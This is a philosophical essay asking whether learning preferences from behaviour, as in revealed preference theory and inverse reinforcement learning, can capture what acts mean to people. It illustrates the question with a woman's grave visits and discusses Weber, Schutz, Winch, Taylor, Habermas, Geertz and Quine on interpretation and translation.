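# Can learning preferences from behaviour capture what people find significant?

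## Choices, preferences and significance

Economists and machine-learning researchers both try to infer what people want from what they do. An economist may use car sales to estimate what buyers care about in a car, and an engineer may use recorded trips to estimate what drivers care about on the road. Models built this way can predict behaviour well. An old objection from the philosophy of social science is that conduct also has a meaning for the person acting, and that an observer can predict the conduct without grasping that meaning. Whether there is such a gap between prediction and understanding, and whether anyone could close it, depends a good deal on what "preference" and "meaning" cover.

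In an invented case, a woman visits her father's grave on nine Sundays in ten. A neighbour who counted her visits for a year could predict that she would come next Sunday and would probably be right. But the count fits at least three explanations. She may be grieving and feel close to him at the grave. She may have promised him before he died that she would come, and keep her word whatever she feels now. Or she may want to protect her standing in the village, where her neighbours notice who neglects their dead. She may have more than one of these reasons, and may not know how much each matters to her. Missing a Sunday because of flu would also mean something different in each case. If she is grieving, she would be sad not to go. If she promised, it would be a lapse, and she might try to make up for it on Monday. If she is concerned about her standing, it would hardly matter as long as the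 neighbours knew she was ill.

### Preferences, revealed and otherwise

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it concerns value rather than fact, subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it always involves at least two things, which a wish need not. Knowing how someone ranks two options is not enough to know why they rank them that way.

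The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that economists' preferences are "total", meaning that they take in everything the agent regards as relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. In his example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is dieting and whether the second scoop will drip on his suit. On this reading, "she prefers going to staying at home" describes the combined result of grief, promise and reputation.

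Some writers also speak of partial preferences, which rank options in one respect only, and philosophers often treat these as the agent's different reasons. The three stories about the grave would then be three sets of partial preferences that happen to produce the same total preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival view, on which people construct their total preferences when someone elicits them, and the partial ones are often rationalisations after the fact. If that is true of the woman, she may have had no settled reason for her visits before anyone asked.

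A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone based on what they choose from the available options. In the simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if they pick X from a set that also contains Y. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference this way and drop the reference to mental states. Economists and philosophers still argue over how much of that programme to keep. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that standard economics does not address mental processes, so a preference is only a summary of a pattern of choices.

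Hausman thinks this is untenable. He holds that preferences are states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Suppose the woman stays at home one Sunday because she wrongly believes the churchyard is locked. An observer who does not know about the belief will attribute to her a preference she does not have. His second complaint bears more directly on meaning. If preferences attach only to the immediate objects of choice, then "she preferred it" correctly answers every question about why anyone did anything but explains nothing.

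### The same woman as a learning problem

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning and finds that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics independently. Their vocabulary differs slightly. In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, while economists usually use the word for a tax or a regulation. The woman's policy is to go with probability 0.9 if it is Sunday. A program can learn such a rule directly from pairs of situations and actions, without assuming that she has a goal. Researchers call this imitation learning.

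A *reward function* adds that assumption. It gives a number to each state or action, and the researcher models the agent as trying to accumulate as much of it as possible over time. If s stands for the state, a for the action and r for the reward, the agent maximises the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + β·r(s₁, a₁) + β²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In chess the rewards are easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. For most of what people do, nobody knows what numbers to write. Rawat and Rust repeat an example about robots, for which it is unclear what reward would correspond to cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

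In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a researcher tries to infer a reward function from people's observed behaviour, given a model of how they turn rewards into actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as an alternative to imitation. The engineer recovers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and can then train a new policy to do well by that reward. This is attractive because a reward function may give guidance in situations the expert never faced, while a policy copied from demonstrations covers the situations they contain.

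In many versions of IRL, the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, meaning properties of a state or action that the learner can represent and assign value to. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A similar model of visits to the grave might use the weather, the length of the walk and the number of neighbours nearby. If the features don't include her promise to her father, the learner cannot give the promise any weight, and may attribute its influence to some feature that happens to accompany it. Rawat and Rust report an early criticism of IRL that features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

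The model linking rewards to actions does some of the work as well. The commonest one assumes that people usually take the better option but with some randomness, so that the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their value, counting later consequences. For the woman the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, and its natural logarithm is about 2.2. So going is worth about 2.2 units more to her than staying, in a unit that depends on how much randomness the model assumes. It is 2.2 for the grieving woman, 2.2 for the one who promised and 2.2 for the one with an eye on the neighbours. (Many different reward functions would fit her behaviour equally well, even before anyone asks about reasons.)

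*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related way of training language models. Developers ask people to compare pairs of outputs, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly on the reward model.

### What an act means to someone

The *significance* of an act, object or situation is what it means to a person and why it matters to them, as distinct from whether they choose it. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor called this experiential meaning, to distinguish it from the meaning of words. He held that it is always the meaning of something, for a subject, and in a field, that is, in relation to the meanings of other things.

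Taylor says meaning is *for a subject*, so a grave has meaning only for someone. It has one meaning for the dead person's daughter and perhaps a different one for the man who mows the grass. Taylor's subject can be a single person, a group, or human beings in general. When a thing has meaning for human beings in general, particular people may fail to see the meaning it has for them.

That it is *of something* means that the same act can be described in two ways. She walks to a certain plot and stands there for ten minutes, and in doing so she keeps faith with her father. She can only keep faith by doing something that also has a plainer description, but it didn't have to be this particular act. If she had emigrated, she might light a candle in her kitchen every Sunday and mean the same thing by it.

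The condition that meaning comes *in a field* is less obvious. A thing has its meaning by contrast with other things, so its meaning can change when theirs do. Taylor's example is a subordinate's behaviour, which may strike us as respectful, cringing, ironical or insolent. Each of these descriptions gets its sense from the others, and the whole range is available only in a society with relations of rank and command. A weekly visit to a grave is faithful by contrast with the neglect that the village would recognise and talk about. Where families go once a year, visiting every week might seem excessive, or a sign that something was wrong.

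The daughter's feelings about her father and her sense of being bound by a promise are personal, or what Taylor calls subjective, and would remain so even if every daughter in the village had similar ones. Cultural meanings depend on shared practices. Marking a slip of paper counts as voting only where there is a practice of voting, and standing at a grave honours the dead only where people honour them that way. Taylor calls the meanings built into such practices inter-subjective, because they could not belong to any one person. He also describes common meanings, which people hold and know that they hold together. The survival of a francophone identity in Quebec is one, because all public debate there refers to it. A taste that nearly everyone has, but that only market researchers know about, is widespread but is not a common meaning.

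A visit's personal meaning can differ from its cultural meaning. If the woman goes to protect her standing, she relies on everyone's understanding of what a Sunday visit is, but she may feel none of what it is supposed to express.

### The wink and the twitch

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle came up with the usual example of how much a description of behaviour can leave out, which most people know from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's version in *Thick Description* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch. The other is deliberately winking at a friend to pass on a particular message, using a code they both know, without the rest of the company noticing. The two movements are identical, so a film of their eyelids would not show which boy was winking.

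Then a third boy makes fun of the wink by exaggerating it. He might practise beforehand in front of a mirror, and then he is only rehearsing, not twitching, winking or mocking anyone. The original winker may have been faking, to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that did not exist. A *thin description* records what was done, and in every case a boy contracted his eyelids. A *thick description* adds the context and meaning that determine which act it was. According to Geertz, Ryle held that contracting one's eyelids on purpose, where a code exists that makes this a signal, is winking, so the winker does one thing rather than two.

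Geertz concluded from this that culture is public. The code that makes a movement a wink is not hidden in anyone's head, so an ethnographer who wants to know what happened has to learn the code as well as watch the boys.

The example only partly fits the case of the grave. A twitch is not an action, whereas the woman acts deliberately in all three stories, so the closer comparison is between the winker and the boy who mocks him. Geertz also specifies that the camera in his story records the two movements *alone*. Film of the whole afternoon would include the friend's grin and the other boys' laughter, and it is an open question how much of the difference between winking and mocking would still be missing.

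### Three questions

"Can we learn what matters to people from their behaviour?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence:

1. Can behaviour predict a person's further choices?
2. Can it reveal what they want, and how strongly?
3. Can it reveal the understanding under which they act?

Prediction is the easiest to test, because a researcher can hold back some of the data. According to Rawat and Rust, when Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted an IRL model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the held-out paths. A result like this is good evidence that a model fits drivers' behaviour in the conditions where it was recorded, but weaker evidence about what the drivers want, since a program that merely copied their habits might do as well.

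Seeing what someone gives up for something helps us learn how much they want it. If the woman still goes when the bus fare doubles, or turns down paid work on Sundays, we can begin to put something like a price on her visits. Estimates of this sort let economists study policies that haven't been tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past experience is hardly any guide to what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In their simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol made most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions. This conclusion is about what people want as well as what they would buy, and it depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

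It is harder to get evidence about how a person understands what she is doing, and people disagree about what would count. Behaviour could still provide some, if circumstances change so that different explanations of her visits predict different actions. For example, she might still go when the whole village is away at a fair, or stop after finding a letter in which her father releases her from the promise. Such observations could rule out an explanation only if someone had already thought of it, and her own account might supply one that nobody had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between treating what people say about their preferences as more behaviour, on a par with the rest, and treating it as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Her words carry more weight on the second view, though she may be mistaken about herself or embarrassed to mention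 the neighbours. Knowledge of the village's customs is another kind of evidence, which helps show what a Sunday visit can mean there but not which of those meanings it has for her.

People who can predict what someone will do may not know why, and the reverse is also true. The neighbour with the tally could be right every week and have no idea why she goes. Her sister might have been there when she made the promise and still be unable to guess which Sunday she will miss.

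## The case for a participant's understanding

The woman's sister, who was there when she made her promise, has an advantage over the neighbour who only counts the visits. That advantage could have several sources. She has heard the woman explain herself. She knows what a promise to a dying man is, and what people in the village would call breaking one. She probably also has an opinion on whether such a promise still binds someone ten years later. A person can have one of these advantages without the others. A newcomer might hear the woman's explanation and understand little of it, and an old man in the next village might know all about such promises without ever having met her.

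In the terms that philosophers of social science use, the sister has the *participant's standpoint*, the position of someone who uses a practice's concepts and can treat its reasons as good or bad. The neighbour, so far as he merely counts and predicts, has the *observer's standpoint*. People who say that social science needs the participant's standpoint may mean any of three things:

1. An investigator needs people's testimony, meaning their own account of what they are doing and why.
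2. An investigator needs their concepts, such as *promise*, *vote* or *insult*, whether or not anyone gives an account of anything.
3. An investigator has to assess their reasons, and so take some view of whether the reasons are good.

Most of the famous arguments support the claim about concepts. Alfred Schutz, Peter Winch and Charles Taylor all defend it, and Max Weber accepts something close to it. Jürgen Habermas defends the claim about assessing reasons, and Taylor sometimes comes close to it. None of the five thinks people's testimony settles why they act, although critics have sometimes written as if the whole position depended on this idea.

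### Weber's two tests

In *Definition of Sociology*, Weber describes sociology as an attempt to understand social action by interpreting it, and so to explain its course and effects. He counts behaviour, including deliberately doing nothing, as action when the person attaches a subjective meaning to it.

He distinguishes two kinds of understanding. In *direct* understanding we see what someone is doing, for example that a man is chopping wood, or that a woman reaching for a door knob is about to shut the door. In *explanatory* understanding we grasp why, by placing the act in a wider context that makes sense of it. The man chopping wood may be working for a wage, laying in firewood, taking exercise or working off a rage. A man who aims a gun may belong to a firing squad, be fighting an enemy or want revenge. The neighbour understands the churchyard visits directly, while grief, promise and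 reputation are three attempts to explain them.

Weber requires such an explanation to be both adequate in meaning and causally adequate. It is adequate in meaning if the parts of the conduct fit together by our ordinary habits of thought and feeling. It is causally adequate if experience gives us some reason to expect people to act this way. In his example, the correct answer to a sum is adequate in meaning, but a causal account of people doing sums would cover how often they get them right and which mistakes they tend to make.

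Neither test is enough by itself. For Weber, a regularity that we can't connect with any intelligible motive remains an incomprehensible statistic, however exactly we measure it. A story that makes sense explains nothing until there is evidence that people behave that way. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, passes both tests. It makes sense that people would keep coins worth more than their face value and spend the others, and there is statistical evidence that the undervalued coins disappear from circulation.

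Other explanations are harder to check. The historian Eduard Meyer thought the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea had shaped the culture of the West. As Weber points out, the only direct check is to look at how the Persians behaved in places where they won, such as Egypt and Jerusalem. Often historians don't have even that, and have to imagine that one motive was absent and work out what would have happened. Weber calls this a dangerous and uncertain procedure.

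All three stories about the grave are adequate in meaning, so we can't tell which is true by asking whether each makes sense. Weber gives three reasons for treating any interpretation as no more than a plausible hypothesis. People's conscious motives may hide their real ones, even from themselves, so even an honest self-analysis has only "a relative value". Acts that look alike may come from different or even opposed motives. And people often have conflicting motives whose relative strength nobody can estimate until they act.

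So Weber doesn't defer to testimony. He doesn't require fellow feeling either. He thinks putting oneself in another's place is a great help, but one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. He is after the meaning the actor attaches to the act, so a sociologist doesn't have to judge whether people's reasons are good. He leaves the search for "true" or "valid" meanings to subjects like ethics, logic and jurisprudence.

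The American sociologist Theodore Abel turned Weber's caution into an objection in *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948) (*Verstehen* is German for "understanding"). In his example, the temperature drops suddenly, and Abel sees his neighbour get up from his desk, chop wood, light a fire and go back to work. He concludes that the man felt cold and wanted to get warm. Abel says he reached this conclusion by imagining how the cold would affect someone and what the fire would do for that person, then connecting the two with a maxim from his own experience, that people who are cold look for warmth. This doesn't show that the neighbour lit the fire for that reason. The procedure suggests a hypothesis and makes the behaviour feel familiar, but the hypothesis still needs testing by other means.

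Abel seems to be right about empathy, and Weber had already conceded most of the point. But Abel overlooks that he has described his neighbour as chopping wood and lighting a fire before he applies his maxim. He can give this description because the two of them live in much the same way. If the man had been carrying out a rite, Abel might not have known what he was looking at. Later defenders of understanding mostly build their case on this earlier step, where an investigator decides what needs explaining.

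### Whose concepts say what happened?

The Austrian philosopher Alfred Schutz supplied philosophical foundations for Weber's sociology in his early work, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alfred Schutz*. His *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences* (1954) examines a symposium held two years earlier, at which the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Carl Hempel discussed a long-running controversy. One side held that only the methods of natural science were scientific and that students of human affairs should adopt them entirely.

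Schutz answers that physicists can sort atoms in whatever way suits physics, because atoms have no view of the world. But people have already sorted their world into friends and strangers, gifts and payments, before a sociologist studies them, and they act on that sorting. A sociologist's concepts are therefore second-level concepts, built on the ones people already use. Someone who ignores people's own concepts will also miss some actions completely, such as a merchant's decision not to sell at today's price, which may involve no visible behaviour.

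He also denied that this kind of understanding is private introspection. Jurors deciding whether a defendant killed with premeditation, for example, can argue, cite evidence and persuade one another.

Schutz set several requirements for the social scientist's concepts, and *Methodological Implications of Phenomenological Life-World Analysis* treats the one he called adequacy as the crucial one. Adequacy requires that if someone really acted as a scientific model describes, that person and the people around them could understand the act in everyday terms. An economist may describe the woman's visits with a formula she has never seen, as long as it can be translated into something she could recognise as a way of acting.

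People's behaviour may follow patterns that none of them would recognise, and a rule against describing such patterns would only make science worse. I think Schutz's best reply to this objection is Weber's.

Weber says that regularities are no less important when nobody can "understand" them, and he treats them as conditions under which people act, alongside rainfall and fatigue. On that reading, understanding is required only when a scientist claims to explain conduct by what it means to the people concerned.

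Winch, a British philosopher, gave the claim about concepts its most radical form in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that finding a regularity requires a rule for which events count as the same. Physicists supply this rule themselves, but a student of society also has to deal with the rules of the people under study. In a study of prayer, for example, what counts as praying depends on the religion. In the Gospel parable, a Pharisee and a tax collector both go to the temple to pray, and Winch says that whether they were doing the same kind of thing is a religious question.

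The neighbour's tally depends on such a rule too. Suppose one Sunday the woman walks to the churchyard gate, stands there and goes home. She may think she has failed if she promised to "come and see" her father, but the gate may be close enough if she comes because she feels close to him there. The neighbour has to record a one or a zero, and his figure of nine Sundays in ten depends on his choice.

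Winch concluded that Weber was wrong to look to statistics to confirm interpretations. Statistics may give us a hint that an interpretation is mistaken, but we then need a better interpretation. He said that someone who knew how probable each word was in Chinese writing would not understand Chinese just from knowing that.

Winch allowed investigators to use terms their subjects don't use, if they explain them through concepts their subjects do use. Businessmen have no need of the economists' term "liquidity preference", but economists explain it through things like money, cost and risk, which businessmen deal with every day. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog apply Winch's view to war in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, arguing that war becomes unintelligible if we leave out the ideas involved and attend only to the physical fighting.

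Alasdair MacIntyre's main objection, in a 1967 paper with the same title as Winch's book, is that having a reason is different from acting on it. He takes the case of a man who leaves a room because a hypnotist has told him to. Asked why, the man says quite sincerely that he wanted some fresh air or had a train to catch. To find out whether to believe him, we would have to know whether he would have left even if no such reason had occurred to him. That is a question about causes, of the kind that Winch had wanted to keep out of the understanding of action. (Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that reasons explain actions only when they are also causes.)

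MacIntyre had already argued, in a paper on religion, that the concepts people live by can be incoherent, and that an investigator should be able to say so and explain why nobody noticed. Winch's reply, *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), discusses the Azande of central Africa, who believed that witchcraft runs in families. Strictly, a handful of proven cases would imply that nearly everyone was a witch, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion. Winch thought that a European who pressed it on them would be mistaking the belief for a scientific theory. On Lagerspetz and Ahlskog's reading, Winch saw belief in witchcraft as one of many ways of coping with a world full of conflict and contingency.

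That reply may answer the charge that the Azande are doing bad science, but it doesn't address the case of the hypnotised man. His case is decisive against treating testimony as final, and it also shows that Winch dismissed Weber's demand for causal evidence too quickly. It doesn't refute the claim about concepts, since we can't state the man's false explanation without knowing what it is to catch a train. *Winch's double edged idea of a social science* (2000) divides the book differently, finding its claims about understanding individuals persuasive and its claims about a society's regularities and institutions mixed, with none of them well established.

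### Taylor on votes and questionnaires

When Taylor published *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* in 1971, many political scientists hoped to build their subject on observable behaviour. The essay became a standard reference for those who disagreed. In *Revisiting Charles Taylor's 1971 “Interpretation and the Sciences of Man”*, Yanow (2023) counts seven reprintings in edited collections between 1973 and 2003, and more than 3,600 citations by June 2023.

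Taylor criticises the idea of *brute data*, meaning data that nobody can question by offering another interpretation. Votes look like a good example. If a man raises his hand at the right moment in a meeting, he has voted for the motion, because under the meeting's rules a raised hand counts as a vote. Anyone in doubt can ask him whether he meant to vote.

Taylor grants this, but points out that the man may also be saving the honour of his party or defending free speech, and we often need to know which to understand why he voted. Political scientists turned these meanings into data too, with a questionnaire on which people ticked boxes to show whether they agreed with certain statements about free speech.

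The usual complaint is that whoever wrote the questionnaire had to choose the statements, and must have relied on their own understanding of what people care about. Defenders usually replied, in an argument resembling Abel's point about empathy, that it doesn't matter where a hypothesis comes from. They said the study verifies a correlation, for example that politically active people are more likely to agree with statements meant to express the values behind the political system, and that this correlation holds regardless of the hunch that led to it.

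Taylor has doubts about this answer but doesn't rest his case on them. He objects that this scheme allows a meaning only to belong to an act that everyone can identify or to be an opinion in some individual's head, and that the meanings that make up a practice are neither.

Taylor's example is negotiation. To negotiate, people have to see themselves as separate parties who are free to enter an agreement or walk away, and they need some idea of bargaining in good faith. In the traditional Japanese village, as Taylor describes it in simplified form, social life depended on unanimous decisions, and two parties openly pursuing opposed aims would have destroyed the consensus. The villagers lacked the practice of bargaining, not just a word for it. Their not having heard of Newton's mechanics was a different kind of lack, because the sky it describes was the same for them as for Newton.

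The practice of voting likewise requires that people can tell a valid vote from an invalid one, and a free choice from a forced one. Taylor compares these distinctions to the rules of chess, without which someone would only be pushing a piece of wood around a board.

A survey can show whether people approve of negotiation, but it can't show in the same way what negotiation is, because both those who approve of it and those who detest it must already understand the practice to answer. Taylor thinks one reason the young radicals of his time hated the bargaining society so bitterly is that they understood it so well. He contrasts them with children at a mission school who take up the ideals of a foreign society. The children may hold exactly the same beliefs as its members, but as abstract ideals, because they don't live among the practices those beliefs belong to.

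Taylor argues that an investigator can collect testimony from thousands of people, as surveys often do, and still misread the practice they take part in. He accuses political scientists of making this mistake when they compared every society by how it managed "interest articulation" and "interest aggregation". Those terms came from a culture of bargaining, so the resulting theory ranked the North Atlantic democracies as the most politically developed.

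The philosopher Michael Martin made three main objections. He thought Taylor's conception of social science was too narrow and excluded questions that social scientists rightly ask. He thought it too restrictive to require theoretical concepts to connect, even indirectly, with the actors' own understanding. And he thought objective interpretation was possible, whereas Taylor had written as if it were not.

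Taylor has an answer to the first two. He allows that if we take a practice like voting for granted, we can treat individual votes as data and correlate them with other things. We can find out whether rain lowers turnout without a theory of what voting means, but we need one to explain voting as an institution. Taylor also calls the opposing approach "sterile", which is a stronger claim than this argument supports.

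Martin's objection about objectivity is more serious. Taylor holds that interpretations rest on other interpretations, in a hermeneutic circle. We explain shame by referring to shameful situations and to the wish to hide. But hiding out of shame is different from hiding from an armed pursuer, and we can't explain the difference without mentioning shame again. If someone doesn't follow, we have no neutral evidence to show them. Taylor says the right response to "I don't understand" may sometimes be "change yourself". He thinks the better of two positions is the one from which a person can understand both, but two opposed camps could each claim this of their own position. He also admits that the argument will only carry weight with people who already hold the better position.

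*Returning to the Interpretive Turn* (2013) defends Taylor against Martin and other critics, drawing on his later work, in which he says more about comparing rival accounts. On this view, an interpretation can gain some objectivity by making better sense of the same history than its competitors do.

The 1971 essay gives the example of medieval Catholics and Puritans, who could only condemn each other as idolaters or heretics. Later historians had a general idea of the sacred, and could describe both sides as taking different stances towards it. A reader who belongs to neither camp can see that this is an improvement, because it makes sense of each side's conduct without relying on the other's insults. This check is weaker than an experiment, but it gives Martin part of what he asked for.

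Another critic, Terry Pinkard, asked why the human sciences should be special if natural scientists don't have brute data either. *Returning to the Interpretive Turn* replies that Taylor's case always depended less on the data than on the claim that people are partly made up of their interpretations of themselves.

### Being wrong about oneself

That claim matters most when people misinterpret themselves. The woman may sincerely say that she goes to the grave out of grief, when in fact she dreads what the neighbours would say if she didn't. If she can be wrong about this, it might seem better to set her account aside and let an observer work out the cause.

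Taylor agrees that a participant can be wrong about herself. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he writes that interpretation aims to replace a "confused, incomplete, partly erroneous self-interpretation by a correct one". An interpreter looks at what she does as well as what she says, much as a historian reads a document alongside the events it refers to. A person's account of her own feelings may be inauthentic, in bad faith, or just wrong-headed, and Taylor rejects the idea that believing it makes it true.

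Taylor has two main reasons for denying that this gives authority back to the observer. The first is that how people interpret their feelings is part of what the feelings are. Someone who reads a powerful novel may come to recognise an emotion she had no name for, and he thinks there is no sharp line between learning to identify it and becoming able to feel it. If the woman takes her unease on a missed Sunday to be guilt, she will want to make amends, but if she takes it to be sadness, she may look for comfort. Her mistake about herself is therefore part of what needs explaining. An account that mentioned her fear of gossip but left out her sincere belief that she was grieving would wrongly describe her as calculating.

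The second reason is that the correction is itself an interpretation. An observer who says "this is fear of disgrace, and she calls it grief" is using two concepts of the same sort as hers, and claiming that one of them makes better sense of her life. To do this, the observer has to know what disgrace is. Taylor adds that if she accepted the correction, she would probably behave differently. She might stop going, or go for a better reason, and then the account that had been true of her would need revising.

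The argument works well where the truth about someone also concerns what things mean to them, as it does if the woman is really afraid of disgrace. But MacIntyre's hypnotised man left the room because of an instruction he can't remember, so the hypnotist's causal account replaces his story about the train. We don't need the story to explain why he left, though we still have to explain why he came up with it.

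The argument also doesn't show that the corrector has to be a full participant. A shrewd visitor who had learned what disgrace means in the village might see through the woman before her sister did. Taylor rules out only observers who try to manage without such concepts, and many observers do use them.

Taylor and Weber also disagree about prediction. Taylor says that we cannot judge the human sciences by how well they predict, because outside events interfere, interpretations don't allow fine measurement, and, above all, people change how they understand themselves, so the terms needed to describe their future may not exist yet. Nobody in medieval Europe could have predicted the Puritans in the terms we now use to understand them. This is a good reason not to expect a science that forecasts events like the Reformation. But we can still test an account of why a woman visits a grave by checking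 whether she goes when the neighbours are away, and here Weber's demand for evidence seems the better policy.

### Taking a position on reasons

Habermas goes further than the others, saying that a social scientist can interpret objectively by adopting the attitude of a "virtual participant". He makes this argument in *The Problem of Meaning Interpretation in Social Sciences* (2008), a translation of work he had published in German in 1981. He starts from how people use language to coordinate their actions. When they speak to each other, they make *validity claims*, which the other person can accept or dispute. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguishes claims that something is true, that it is right, and that the speaker is sincere.

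Suppose the woman tells her sister, "I have to go, I promised him." She is claiming that she did promise, that the promise still binds her, and that this is really why she is going. For Habermas, understanding what she says means knowing what reasons could support it. Reasons can be good or bad, and an investigator who wrote down "promise" without any idea of how a promise could oblige someone would know only that the word tends to come before a walk to the churchyard. So the investigator has to think the reason through, and has only her own standards to start from. She is a *virtual* participant because she follows the argument as the sisters do but doesn't have to decide whether to go.

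This conflicts with Weber, who left questions of validity to other subjects. Yet some of what Weber recommends supports Habermas. To explain how a general conducted a campaign, he suggests first working out what the rational course would have been, given the general's aims and full knowledge of the situation, and then treating errors and emotions as departures from it. A historian can't identify an error without judging what the right decision was. Weber calls this procedure a convenience of method, and it applies only to the choice of means. Where people's ultimate values are very different from ours, he thinks we may have to accept them as given.

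Habermas holds that describing something as a reason already involves evaluating it, even if the person describing it doesn't yet feel able to judge whether it is sound. He expected the objection that people understand reasons all the time without assessing them. For example, a historian of astrology can explain why a court astrologer advised a prince to delay his wedding. She needs to know which conjunctions of planets counted as unlucky, and her opinion of astrology seems irrelevant. But she probably does have one, since she would explain an astrologer's successful prediction quite differently from an astronomer's.

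This only partly answers the objection. The historian has to know what would count for or against the advice among astrologers, and she has to be able to tell a competent astrologer from a careless one. Someone who only recorded which words preceded which couldn't make these assessments. But the historian makes them by astrology's own standards. Habermas wants her to apply her own standards too, and the example suggests that she could explain the advice before doing so. She applies her own standards when she asks a further question, such as why people kept trusting astrologers for so long.

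Taylor says that the human sciences are moral sciences and that our capacity to understand others depends on how we live. He thinks we find it very hard to grasp a view of life that is incompatible with our own, but that it would be too simple to say that people can understand only the ideologies they subscribe to. His position therefore allows that we sometimes understand such a view.

### Understanding a practice without joining it

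Anthropologists gain this kind of understanding as part of their work, and Geertz's *"From the Native's Point of View"* (1974) describes how. Geertz was responding to the publication in 1967 of Bronisław Malinowski's private diary, which embarrassed the profession. Malinowski had been its model of a fieldworker at home among the people he studied, but the diary showed that he had often disliked the Trobriand Islanders and wished he were somewhere else. He had nevertheless understood a great deal about them, and Geertz asked how he could have done so, if not through any special sympathy.

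He answered with two terms borrowed from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. People use *experience-near* concepts effortlessly to describe what they and their fellows see, feel or think, while specialists use *experience-distant* concepts for their own purposes. "Love" is experience-near and "object cathexis", a psychoanalyst's term for emotional investment in someone, is experience-distant. The difference is one of degree, with "fear" nearer to experience than "phobia".

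Geertz thought that an ethnographer needs both experience-near and experience-distant concepts. With only the first, her account of witchcraft would read as though a witch had written it, and with only the second, as though a geometer had. She has to grasp the concepts that other people find natural well enough to connect them with the more general ones that theorists use.

In Java, Bali and Morocco, he says, he studied the words, images, institutions and behaviour through which people presented themselves to one another, rather than trying to imagine himself as a rice farmer or a tribal sheikh. He compares succeeding at this to catching an allusion or seeing a joke. Someone can see why a joke is funny to the people who tell it, and perhaps predict when they will laugh, without finding it funny.

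An ethnographer in the woman's village would need to understand what the villagers consider neglect of the dead. She would have to know, for example, that missing a Sunday at harvest time isn't neglect, and that sending a child with flowers counts for something, but not much. She could then connect this local idea with an experience-distant concept such as social sanction, which the villagers would never use. She wouldn't need to have lost a father herself, or to believe that anyone owes the dead a visit. She would listen to the woman's account of her reasons, and might conclude that it wasn't true.

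Geertz's distinction supports the claim about concepts without requiring an investigator to accept people's testimony or endorse their reasons. But it doesn't describe the kind of detached observer some of Taylor's opponents had in mind. Geertz lived near the people he wrote about. He could ask them what they meant, and they could correct him when he got things wrong. It is a separate question whether he could have learned the same concepts from a good enough record of what they did.

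## The case that an observer can work out meaning from behaviour

Small children learn what "promise" means without having it translated. They hear people say "I promise", notice what happens afterwards, try the word themselves and get corrected. The woman who visits the grave and her sister must have learned it this way. If participants learn their concepts from what they can see and hear, a stranger who paid enough attention might learn the same concepts from the same evidence.

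The best philosophical case for inferring meaning from behaviour starts with a thought experiment used by W. V. Quine, David Lewis and Donald Davidson. Each imagined a stranger who begins with no idea what someone means, believes or wants, and asked how far that person's behaviour would settle these questions.

### Quine's field linguist

In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine imagines a linguist living among people whose language no outsider has learned, with no interpreter. Quine called the linguist's task *radical translation*. When a rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Rabbit", because he might have said that in the speaker's place. He then says "Gavagai" himself when other rabbits appear, and looks for approval. He has to guess which responses mean yes and no, and if he guesses wrong, his later work will go badly and he will have to start again.

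The translator starts with sentences about what everyone present can see. He splits them into words, matches the words with English ones, and uses the matches to guess the meaning of sentences that have nothing to do with the scene in front of him.

Quine held that others can learn everything about what people's words mean by watching what they openly do and the situations they do it in. A linguist working out an unfamiliar language has little evidence, but its native speakers learned it from evidence of the same kind.

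So far this favours the observer, but Quine drew a negative conclusion from it. He argued that two linguists working separately could write translation manuals that both fitted everything the speakers did, even though each contained translations the other linguist would reject. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine meant that there is no fact about which translation is correct, not that the correct one is hard to discover.

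The rabbit example illustrates only a weaker point. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and the linguist's evidence doesn't settle which of the two the word "gavagai" refers to, though the whole sentence is still easy to translate. Quine gave a real example from Japanese, where the phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a classifier and a noun. Either the classifier goes with the numeral, as a way of counting animals, and the noun means "ox", or the noun means "cattle" and the classifier means "head of". The phrase means five oxen either way, and *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his verdict that between the two accounts "there is no question of right and wrong".

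Quine admitted that he had no example from a real language to support the stronger claim, that whole sentences can have conflicting translations. Radical translation is rare, and nobody will do it successfully twice for the same language. He relied instead on an artificial example involving unusual geometries and on a general argument about how little evidence translators have.

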